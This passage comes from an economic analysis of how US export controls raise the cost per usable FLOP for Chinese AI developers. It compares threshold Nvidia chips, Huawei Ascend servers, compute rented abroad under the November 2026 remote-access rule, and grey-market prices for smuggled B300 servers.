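| H20 | B300 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.066 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| B30A | B300 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| H200, no tariff | B300 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| H200, buyer pays the 25% tariff | B300 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

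The H20's multiplier roughly doubled between the two comparisons, although the chip did not change, because American buyers moved from the H200 to the B300. If the threshold stays where it is, a chip built to fit under it can be tolerable in its first year and a poor buy two years later.

The H20 figures are probably still too low for a very large run. Matching 25,000 B300s would take about 380,000 H20s, nearly four times as many chips as in the Meta cluster that was productive only 44 percent of the time with ordinary recovery methods. The table's use of 16-bit speed also favours the older chips. An American developer that trains entirely in 4 bits gets 1.56 times as much out of a B300, which raises the H20's multiplier to about 9.8 and the untaxed H200's to about 3.0. The B30A's multiplier stays the same because the chip is from the same generation as the B300.

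### The gap in peak speed and the gap per dollar

Del Sozzo and colleagues measure the controls' effect with two simpler ratios. The first is the highest TPP of any chip Nvidia sells in the United States divided by the highest TPP of any chip it could export under each rule.

| Rule | Best exportable chip | Gap in peak TPP | Gap in TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 rule | H800 | 3.54× | not given |
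| "2025" rule | H20 | 23.6× | 5.16× |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 3.54× | 2.57× |

Their "2025" label refers to the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, but the thresholds they apply are the ones BIS introduced in October 2023.

Del Sozzo and colleagues call it interesting that the gap returned to exactly 3.54. It did so because the H800 and the H200 share the H100's TPP of 15,800, and both gaps compare that figure with the B300's 56,000. The 3.54 for the 2022 rule is also a poor measure of the rule's effect, because it compares an H800, which Nvidia had to stop exporting in 2023, with a chip from 2025. While the rule was in force, an H800 matched the H100 in TPP, so there was no gap. Had the rule survived, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slow links, since the rule put no limit on the TPP of such a chip.

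The gap per dollar is closer to the right input for a price model. It fell from 5.16 with the H20 to 2.57 with the H200, so a foreign buyer could get twice as much TPP for the same money once the H200 was available. Using the B300's 16-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed lowers the gap to 3.3 for the H20 and 1.65 for the H200, close to the 3.6 and 1.7 in the last column of the table of multipliers. The 2.57 excludes the tariff, and would rise to 3.2 if the buyer paid all of it.

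Del Sozzo and colleagues add that their gaps assume effective controls and no comparable chips from outside the United States. They doubt that any such gap will last, and compare the controls with Britain's failed attempts to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the Industrial Revolution. But a control that fails after decades can still be expensive for the buyer in the meantime, so the comparison is less relevant to a model that prices chips year by year.

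### How far threshold chips narrow the penalty

The A800, H800 and B30A are good evidence that limits on individual chips add little to the buyer's costs. Each time BIS publishes a threshold, Nvidia has a strong incentive to design the most useful chip that fits under it. Based on the figures above, the wedge was 10 to 20 percent for the H800 and would have been about 24 percent at most for the B30A if Nvidia had charged the expected price. A well-funded developer could afford either.

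However, BIS can move the threshold once it sees the new chip. In 2023 it said it was widening the controls because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training, so the A800 and H800 could be sold to China for only about a year. BIS can also restrict a chip without changing the published limits. In 2025 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20, although the chip was within every published limit. A Chinese company planning a cluster over several years cannot assume that today's price wedge will last, and may pay extra for chips whose supply Washington can't cut off.

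The H20 narrowed the penalty for inference but not for training. IFP says that it outperforms the banned H100 at inference, where memory bandwidth matters most. The H100 has 70 percent of the H200's bandwidth, so if the H20 does at least as well as the H100, u is 0.7 or more against an H200 for inference, and m is about 0.7 or less. A Chinese company running finished models would have paid less per word than an American company with H200s, while Chinese companies training models paid two to three times as much per FLOP. Reading a user's question depends more on arithmetic than writing the answer does, so the relative cost of a real service would fall between those two cases. The January 2026 test includes memory bandwidth as well as TPP, which makes it harder to repeat the H20's design.

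Chinese officials have also blocked purchases of threshold chips, barring companies in autumn 2025 from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another downgraded Nvidia card. IFP suggested that Beijing wanted either to create demand for domestic chips or to gain leverage to obtain the B30A. IFP expected the restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink if Beijing cared about not falling further behind, since Chinese factories could not meet demand. A year later, Beijing was holding back H200s as well. Either it put self-sufficiency ahead of compute, or it thought it had enough compute from other sources. In both cases, a threshold chip's low price does not help developers who are barred from buying it.

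IFP's main worry about the B30A was quantity. It estimated that with all exports banned and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, and that allowing the B30A would cut this to less than four times. The estimate assumes that Nvidia would have sent China 26 percent or more of its planned production. If factories could not expand to fill the extra orders, some of those chips would come out of American and allied supply. That would raise the price for permitted buyers, and so reduce m without lowering the price China pays.

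### The H200 episode

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much better chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200's TPP of 15,800 is well below the new threshold of 21,000, while the B30A's reported 30,000 is above it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

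To sell to China, an exporter had to show that the sales would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. The Chinese recipient had to screen its own users, and a laboratory in the United States had to test a sample from every shipment. Sales to China were capped at half the volume sold to American customers, and that cap would rise only slowly once American customers moved to newer chips.

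TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the testing requirement meant that an H200 bound for China had to enter the United States first, where the 25 percent tariff applied. The eight cards make up about four-fifths of the price of a server, so the tariff adds about 20 percent to the server's price if the buyer bears all of it. If Nvidia absorbed it, m would stay at 1.9 instead of rising to 2.2. In a similar earlier arrangement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. To keep the same amount after paying, Nvidia would have had to raise its Chinese prices by about 18 percent.

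Few H200s reached Chinese data centres for months. Washington approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but The Indian Express reports that Chinese regulators withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November, according to Financial Express. At the speed Nvidia's engineers measured on H100s, which have the same peak speed, 10,000 H200s would take more than ten months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

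In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2 percent of its revenue. Nvidia did not say how much of that came from the H200. If all of it did, at $40,000 to $55,000 a card, Nvidia sold 44,000 to 60,000 H200s. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would be worth at least $24 billion at those prices, so that quarter's sales cannot include most of them.

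On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left the company the week before, and BIS had just tightened its rules on remote access. The m of about 2 for the H200 therefore reflects a price that was available to Chinese buyers only briefly, for limited numbers of chips, and with the consent of both governments.

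### What remained on sale

Kress's statement covered the licensed Hopper chips, the H200 and the H20. Washington has never approved the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips for China. That leaves the cards that fall below the thresholds and need no licence. Del Sozzo and colleagues name two, the L2 and the L20, from Nvidia's Ada Lovelace generation. Nvidia also built the RTX Pro 6000D for China, but Chinese regulators told companies not to buy it.

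It is unclear whether Nvidia was still selling any of these cards in China in December 2026. If it was, they would have been of little use to a developer planning a large training run. The L2 and L20 have lower TPPs than the H20, and it takes about 15 H20s to match one B300 in 16-bit arithmetic.

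## Pricing Chinese chips and rented capacity abroad

By the time Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026, Chinese developers relied heavily on accelerators designed in China and on Nvidia chips rented in foreign data centres. On the assumptions below, the Chinese chips cost two to four times as much per usable FLOP as the B300. Until the US Commerce Department acted against such rentals in November, renting abroad probably cost Chinese developers at most a quarter more than an American company would pay.

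### Pricing a Huawei Ascend server

Huawei sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. Its strongest chip at the end of 2025 was the Ascend 910C, and researchers at DeepSeek concluded that it performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire. That makes u about 0.6 against an H100, or against an H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed. McGuire cites the figure as evidence about training but doesn't describe the test. (Elsewhere he writes that the H100 is 60 percent better than the 910C, which would make u 0.625.)

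McGuire puts the best American chips at about five times the TPP of the best Chinese ones. If he is counting the B300's 4-bit speed, the 910C has a TPP of about 11,000, or 70 percent of the H100's. DeepSeek's figure for the 910C is a little lower, so Huawei's chips apparently achieve a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's do.

The purchase price is the least certain input. The analysts ITIF cited expected Huawei's newer chips to cost 60 to 70 percent as much as an H100. Applying that ratio to the $450,000 H200 server in the earlier comparison gives $270,000 to $315,000 for a server with eight Ascends. The table below uses $300,000 as its middle case, $150,000 (the price of an H20 server) as its low case and the full H200 price as its high case. Servers again make up 71 percent of the permitted buyer's costs, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent. The calculation assumes that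 an Ascend server needs as much power as an H200 server and as much networking as an H20 or H200 server.

| Price of an eight-chip Ascend 910C server | m against the H200 | m against the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| $300,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| $450,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

For the middle case against the H200, the server costs two-thirds as much as its rival, so

m = (0.71 × 0.67 + 0.19 + 0.10) / 0.6 = 1.3

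If the 910C matched the H100's speed, as ITIF's analysts expected of Huawei's newer chips, m would be about 0.8 at the same price. Whether the Ascend makes compute cheaper or more expensive therefore depends more on its measured speed than on its price.

Against the B300, u falls to 0.26, because the H100 has only 44 percent of the B300's 16-bit speed. Even if Huawei gave its servers away, networking and electricity alone would cost about as much per usable FLOP as a complete B300 cluster. If networking costs scale with the amount of work done instead of the number of chips, the middle case drops from 2.5 to 1.9, and Huawei could match the B300's cost by charging about $109,000 a server.

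Electricity makes less difference. If an Ascend server drew twice the assumed power, m would rise by 0.2 against the H200 and 0.3 against the B300.

### Moving the software and keeping the cluster running

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a company that switches to Ascend chips has to adapt or rewrite much of that code. The cost is mostly fixed, so it adds a larger share to the bill for a small cluster. If the switch takes 100 engineers a year at $300,000 each, it costs $30 million. 10,000 Ascends at $300,000 a server cost about $170 million a year before networking, assuming a four-year life and the running costs of the B300 server priced earlier. The switch would then add about 18 percent to the first year's bill, compared with less than 2 percent for 100,000 chips.

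Some companies have already paid much of this cost. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that developers including DeepSeek and Zhipu had been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors and software. DeepSeek and Zhipu will therefore face a smaller m than a rival that starts in 2027.

The risk that a large Ascend cluster cannot keep a long run going is harder to price. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If an Nvidia cluster is productive 90 percent of the time and an Ascend cluster 60 percent, u falls by a third. The middle case then rises from 1.3 to 1.9 against the H200 and from 2.5 to 3.7 against the B300. Comparing the Ascend with a B300 that trains entirely in 4 bits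 has a similar effect.

A fair range for the 910C is therefore 2 to 4 against the B300, with 2.5 as the central estimate, and 1.1 to 1.9 against the H200. The range would be narrower if Chinese developers published goodput figures for long runs on domestic chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark will be models trained entirely on such chips.

### Newer chips from Huawei and Alibaba

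Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in about March 2026, was not clearly better than the 910C before it. Feith testified that June that it still lagged the H100. Six months earlier, McGuire had pointed out that Huawei's own plans showed a lower TPP for both of its 2026 chips than for the 910C, which he thought might mean that Chinese factories were struggling to make strong chips in large numbers. A weaker chip can still be good value if it sells for much less, but Huawei's chips are falling further behind American ones every year. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chips to have 17 times the TPP of Huawei's by the second half of 2027.

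McGuire expected the Ascend 960, the first Huawei chip to beat the H200, at the end of 2027. Huawei now says that the 960DT, a version for training, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the clouds") on the Russian trade site ServerNews. A chip with the H200's speed would have an m of 1.5 against the B300 at $300,000 a server. By the time Huawei could ship it in volume, though, permitted buyers would be moving to Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

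In September 2026 the chief executive of Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company, called its new Zhenwu V900 accelerator the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. That could be true even if the V900 is slower than an H200. If the two were equally fast, the V900's m against the B300 would be 1.5 to 1.9, depending on whether a server cost $300,000 or $450,000. Alibaba's own m may be lower, because it designs the chip itself and so pays the factory and its own engineers but not another designer's profit.

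### Production cost and scarcity

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, pays more to make chips than TSMC does. Around March 2026, the Asia Society, a New York institution that studies Asia, estimated that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and that SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, was about a third of TSMC's.

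The Asia Society doesn't say whether the 40 to 50 percent higher cost already accounts for the lower yield. If it does, a working chip from SMIC costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as one from TSMC. If the figure is instead the extra cost of each silicon wafer (the disc on which a factory prints many chips at once), a working chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. The figures may also not apply to the Ascend chips on sale, since McGuire judged in December 2025 that SMIC could not yet produce chips on any process more advanced than 7 nanometres.

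Even the largest of these multiples would raise the price of a finished accelerator only modestly. Suppose the processor silicon in an Nvidia card costs $1,000 to make. At 4.5 times that cost, Huawei would spend $3,500 more per card, while H200 cards sold for $40,000 to $55,000. Nvidia's profit margin is large enough that Huawei could charge less and still cover much higher manufacturing costs.

Memory is a tighter constraint. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of the fast memory they need. Washington had restricted exports of that memory in December 2024. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so Huawei may not have paid SMIC's costs on many of the chips it sold in 2025. Its costs could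 rise as that stock runs out.

Estimates agree that Huawei produces a small fraction of the computing power Nvidia does. In December 2025 McGuire calculated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, assuming twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025 and rapid growth afterwards. On his median assumptions the share was under 3 percent and would fall to 1 percent by 2027. Later estimates are no higher. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced compute as the United States in 2026, and ServerNews reports that Epoch AI expects less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

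With output this small, $300,000 per server is better read as the price for developers whose orders Huawei accepts. Those it turns away pay whatever their next source of compute charges.

### Why renting abroad cost the least

A Chinese company that rents a B300 in Malaysia gets the same chip and runs the same software as an American company that rents one in Virginia. Its u is therefore close to 1, and m depends almost entirely on the rent.

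Until November 2026, renting capacity abroad was widely regarded as lawful for Chinese companies. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies increasingly trained their models abroad. Techzine reports that Alibaba and ByteDance leased capacity in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators.

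The cost of owning a server gives an estimate of the rent. The B300 server priced earlier costs its American owner $196,500 a year, or $2.80 per chip per hour. The landlord's profit cancels out of m if American and Malaysian landlords take the same percentage. The main reason for a Malaysian landlord to charge a Chinese tenant more is the risk that Washington will end the arrangement early. A landlord worried about that would want to recover the price of the hardware sooner.

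| Landlord recovers the hardware cost over | Yearly cost per server | Cost per chip-hour | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $196,500 | $2.80 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | $242,000 | $3.46 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | $334,000 | $4.77 | 1.7 |

The highest rent in China for a smuggled B300 server in April 2026 was 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.65 per chip-hour. This is a rough upper limit on rents in Malaysia, because a developer in China had little reason to pay more for a distant server than for a local one unless local servers had run out.

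Leases seem to have been long enough to keep rents well below that limit. Oracle, an American cloud company, had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A lease that long would let Oracle recover its costs over five years rather than two. A reasonable estimate of m for large leases in 2025 and most of 2026 is between 1.0 and 1.2, lower than for any other chip that Chinese developers could get for large training runs.

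Rent isn't the full cost of using chips abroad. Distance matters little in training, since the heavy traffic is between chips in the same building and the developer only has to copy its training data across once. It matters more in inference, because every reply has to travel back to a user in China. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad, so some companies must do part of their training at home even when renting abroad is cheaper.

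A tenant also risks losing access to the cluster. If it has a 20 percent chance each year of an interruption that sets its work back three months, it should add about 5 percent to its expected cost. Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease in early November 2026, after American officials expressed concern and before the new rule came out.

Chinese companies could also have rented inside the United States, where m would have been almost exactly 1. The Carnegie Endowment thinks some probably do, but that most prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home. If so, the wedge should include whatever extra they paid to rent in Southeast Asia for privacy.

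### How much compute China rents

Estimates of how much compute Chinese customers rent abroad vary widely, since cloud companies don't publish the figures. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. The upper figure is all the compute that was commercially available to rent anywhere, while the lower one counts only what press reports and company statements linked to Chinese tenants. King thought the true amount was probably close to the lower figure.

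An IFP study of October 2026 estimated that China's remote access would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. IFP expected China's total compute from all sources to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews. Rented chips would supply about a third of China's AI compute, up from a little over a fifth. IFP made the forecast before the rule of November 2026, so it is best read as what China would have rented without the rule.

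ChinaTalk's estimates of remote access as a share of China's compute vary with the method. In April 2026 it estimated more than a third. In November, using a new model, it estimated about a fifth of all compute, but a third of the compute useful for training frontier models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The frontier share is higher because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The frontier share is the better guide for estimating delayed training runs.

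ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

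### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on rented compute, effective 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to or for certain companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) defines these as companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Iran, Belarus and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company elsewhere also counts if it trains models for a Chinese firm.

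Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones, which is about 760 H100s or 214 B300s. At the speed Nvidia's engineers measured, 760 H100s would take more than eleven years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so no frontier training run can stay under the limit.

A data centre operator must also get a licence if it starts providing that much compute to a Chinese company after its chips have arrived. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one or, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". VOA reports that BIS guidance published on 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS will consider each request case by case. Suppliers must check who a data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a data centre's refusal to answer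 as a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth destination, with an exception for approved parties, but BIS's summary names five.

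Compute for commercial recommender systems needs no licence. This exemption could be large, because the company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a short-video platform owner that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The same rented chips can recommend videos or train a language model, so the exemption's effect depends on how strictly BIS checks how the chips are used.

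### What the rule does to the rent

The rule can raise rents even where BIS grants a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could affect a data centre's revenue and the value of the collateral behind its loans. A lender that heeds this warning will charge more interest or want earlier repayment. In the table of rents above, shortening the landlord's recovery period from four years to two raises m from 1.0 to 1.7.

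A Chinese tenant without a licence can't easily rent Nvidia servers abroad just by offering more money. The chips are in demand everywhere, so a landlord can usually rent the same server at a similar price to someone who needs no licence. To accept the Chinese tenant, it would want a premium large enough to cover the risk to its future supply of chips. A small operator with few other customers might accept a higher offer, but the owner of a large site in Johor probably wouldn't.

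ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent in Virginia at American rates, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, includes a scenario in which the Trump administration deliberately lets Chinese companies rent through the big American cloud providers. In that scenario, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 or 3 by 2030. In that case, m would stay close to 1 for as long as Washington allowed the rentals.

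BIS may not enforce the rule fully. ChinaTalk reports that a week after the rule's release, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, and it now considers enforcement uncertain. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it lacked that power. However, on 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to its list of restricted companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

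If BIS enforces the rule, the cost will vary a good deal among Chinese companies. Triolo told VOA that Alibaba and the AI start-up Moonshot rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do. A company that moves from rented B300s at an m of 1.1 to Ascends at 2.5 pays more than twice as much for each usable FLOP.

The supply of Huawei's Ascend chips would also limit any switch away from rented capacity. Feith reports that IFP estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 220,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China rents would take at least two years of production at that rate, even if Huawei sold to nobody else.

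## Pricing smuggled chips

A Chinese developer that cannot rent enough Nvidia chips abroad, or buy enough Ascends at home, can buy smuggled Nvidia chips on the grey market. In late 2025 this was one of the cheapest sources of compute, with an m of about 1.1. By December 2026 the price of a smuggled B300 server had risen more than fivefold, and m was probably about 4 for a large developer.

### The price of a B300 server

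Several news organisations have asked Chinese traders what they charge for a server with eight B300s. Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, found a price of about 7 million yuan in April. The Standard's reprint of their article gives a price of about 4 million for late 2025. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, reports that the Financial Times heard prices above 8 million in June. *倒卖B300* (2026) ("Reselling the B300"), in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports quotes above 15 million yuan in September and of 17 million or more on 10 October.

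The Financial Times reported a price of $2.8 million for October, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Ferreira reported that the Washington Post found asking prices of $3 million to $3.4 million in late November. Three resellers told the South China Morning Post that by early December the price had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks, according to *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

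| Date | Original report | Price in China | American price in the same report | h | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Reuters | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | Reuters | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| June | Financial Times | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| September | Caijing | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $550,000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
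| 10 October | Caijing | 17 million yuan or more ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| October | Financial Times | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Late November | Washington Post | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5.0–6.8 | 3.9–4.9 |
| Early December | South China Morning Post | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 | 2.3–3.2 |

As before, h is the ratio of the two hardware prices, and m assumes identical performance, a four-year life and running costs of $59,000 a year. The exchange rate adds a small error. The prices in Caijing imply about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 22 million yuan is $3.3 million, and December's m would be almost a tenth higher.

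Late in 2025, m for smuggled chips was 1.1, about the same as for rented chips in Malaysia and less than half the central estimate for Huawei's Ascend 910C. This largely explains why so many Chinese buyers chose smuggled chips. Most of the price rise came before the American rule on remote access of November 2026. The Financial Times put the October price at about 19 million yuan, so the price rose by about 15 million yuan in the year before the rule and by about 3 million afterwards.

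### Which American price to use

The November and December rows give quite different values of m for almost the same Chinese price. A $3 million server has an m of 4.4 when compared with a $500,000 American server, and 2.3 when compared with a $1.2 million one.

The lower American prices come from industry sources and are close to what Caijing calls the factory price. The higher ones come from third-party listings, which vary by server maker. Both could be accurate, because American buyers also faced a shortage. Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, put the American rate for a B300 at $7.19 per chip-hour in late November, according to Freedom Bunker. At that rate, a fully rented server would bring in about $504,000 a year, and an owner who had paid $550,000 would recover the price in about 13 months. Anyone able to buy at $550,000 would have done so, which suggests that new customers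 had to pay more.

The right comparison therefore depends on the permitted buyer. A large American laboratory with a long-standing order probably pays about $550,000 or less, which makes m about 4.1. An American start-up that has to buy from a reseller pays roughly the listed prices, and a Chinese rival's m relative to the start-up is 2.3 to 3.2. The laboratory is the better benchmark for estimating delays to the largest training runs.

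### Older and smaller chips

Grey-market prices rose for much weaker hardware too. Thubron reported that the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 between January and June 2026. The price of servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 ($82,000), according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

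An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a seventh of the B300's speed. If an A100 server costs half as much to run as a B300 server and lasts another four years, its m against a $550,000 B300 server rose from 1.3 to 1.8. The smuggled B300's m against the same server rose from about 1.1 to 1.7 over roughly the same period. Chinese buyers were apparently paying similar amounts per usable FLOP for old and new chips, which supports treating compute as a commodity. If the A100 server lasts only two more years, however, its m was 2.6 in June. The rise in A100 prices also gave a windfall to anyone who already owned them.

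The premium on smuggled Blackwell chips fell between July 2025 and the end of the year. DIGITIMES reported that a rack of eight B200s, the B300's predecessor, sold for 3 to 3.5 million yuan in July, a markup of 50 percent. That gives an m of about 1.3.

### Buying and renting

The highest Chinese rent in April 2026 was about $4.65 per chip-hour. This was roughly in line with purchase prices, since an owner who paid $1 million for a server that month needed to charge about $4.40 per chip-hour to cover its cost over four years.

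Comparing that rent with American rents is harder. Liquid Compute's American rate was $7.72 in October, two-thirds above the top Chinese rate in April. Chinese tenants may have paid less than American ones in April, but prices moved too much in those six months to be sure. In 2024, a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, so the rental wedge was minus 40 percent.

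The purchase and rental wedges can differ because the rent on a machine depends on what its owner expects to happen to its price. With P as the purchase price,

yearly rent = running costs + P × (d + r − g)

where d is the share of value the server loses each year through ageing, r is the interest rate and g is the rate at which the owner expects the price of such servers to rise. A Chinese landlord who bought a B300 server for 7 million yuan in April could have sold it for 15 million in September. The gain equals three and a half years of the highest April rent, so a landlord who saw it coming could have charged very little and still come out ahead.

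Under the same formula, buyers face a higher annual cost if they expect prices to fall. In November President Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China within two to three years, Freedom Bunker reports. Suppose a developer pays $3 million for a server, and legal sales cut its value to $600,000 two years later. The hardware has cost the developer $1.2 million a year, and m for those two years is 6.4.

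Legal risk, by contrast, pushes rents up. According to The Standard, many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions. A company that takes on that risk and rents them the hardware will charge for it.

By December, American tenants were paying about 2.6 times what an American owner's server cost to run and replace. A Chinese landlord who had just paid $3 million for a server would need to charge about $11.50 per chip-hour, or 1.6 times the American rent, even though m for buyers was about 4. The wedge for a Chinese company would therefore be much smaller compared with American tenants than with American owners. Landlords with servers from 2025 could charge far less than $11.50, if they had any to spare. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been unavailable to buy or rent through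 his channels.

The November rule widened the rental wedge between China and the United States. Chinese B300 rents rose by nearly 10 percent after mid-November, while the American rate fell by 7 percent between October and late November. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that owners of chips meant for Chinese tenants abroad began looking for other customers, and that sellers offered thousands of B300s outside China.

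### What the premium pays for

A smuggler has to recover the cost of the servers that customs officers seize. In *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), a study of drug prohibition, the economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman set out the arithmetic. Suppose a smuggler spends c on each server, loses it with probability p, and suffers a punishment worth F in money when that happens. If competition drives profits to zero, the price P satisfies

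(1 − p) × P = c + p × F, so P = (c + p × F) / (1 − p)

Enforcement raises the price by making seizure more likely or punishment worse. It can also raise c, because smugglers' suppliers charge more when they face more risk.

If c is the American price and F is zero, each Chinese price implies a seizure rate. The price in late 2025 implies that smugglers lost about 12 percent of their servers, which is believable. April's price implies 45 percent and December's 82 percent. Smugglers would struggle to stay in business at December's rate, yet resellers were still quoting delivery times of several weeks.

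Harsher punishment could explain some of the rise. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker and Nvidia partner, over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. Reuters' sources blamed the scarcity on that case. In August prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal server exports. But if smugglers lost one server in five, punishment could explain the whole rise only if F rose from about $1.3 million per seized server in April to about $9.3 million in December, and a sevenfold increase in eight months is hard to believe.

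Most of the December premium is therefore probably a scarcity premium, which goes to whoever holds the servers. One trader claimed that people in the business had earned about $15 million a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. At $3 million a server, that would take sales of about five servers a month, before expenses. Profits like that should attract new smugglers, who would bring the price down if they could find servers, but Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries in November.

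Demand was also rising, so enforcement does not account for all of the scarcity. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the world's token use (tokens are the units of text that models process) rose from 5 to 32 percent in the year to March 2026, The Standard reports. The B300 is among the best chips for processing tokens. Uncertainty over H200 exports also led some buyers to choose the B300. The available prices are not enough to separate these causes, because enforcement and demand increased together.

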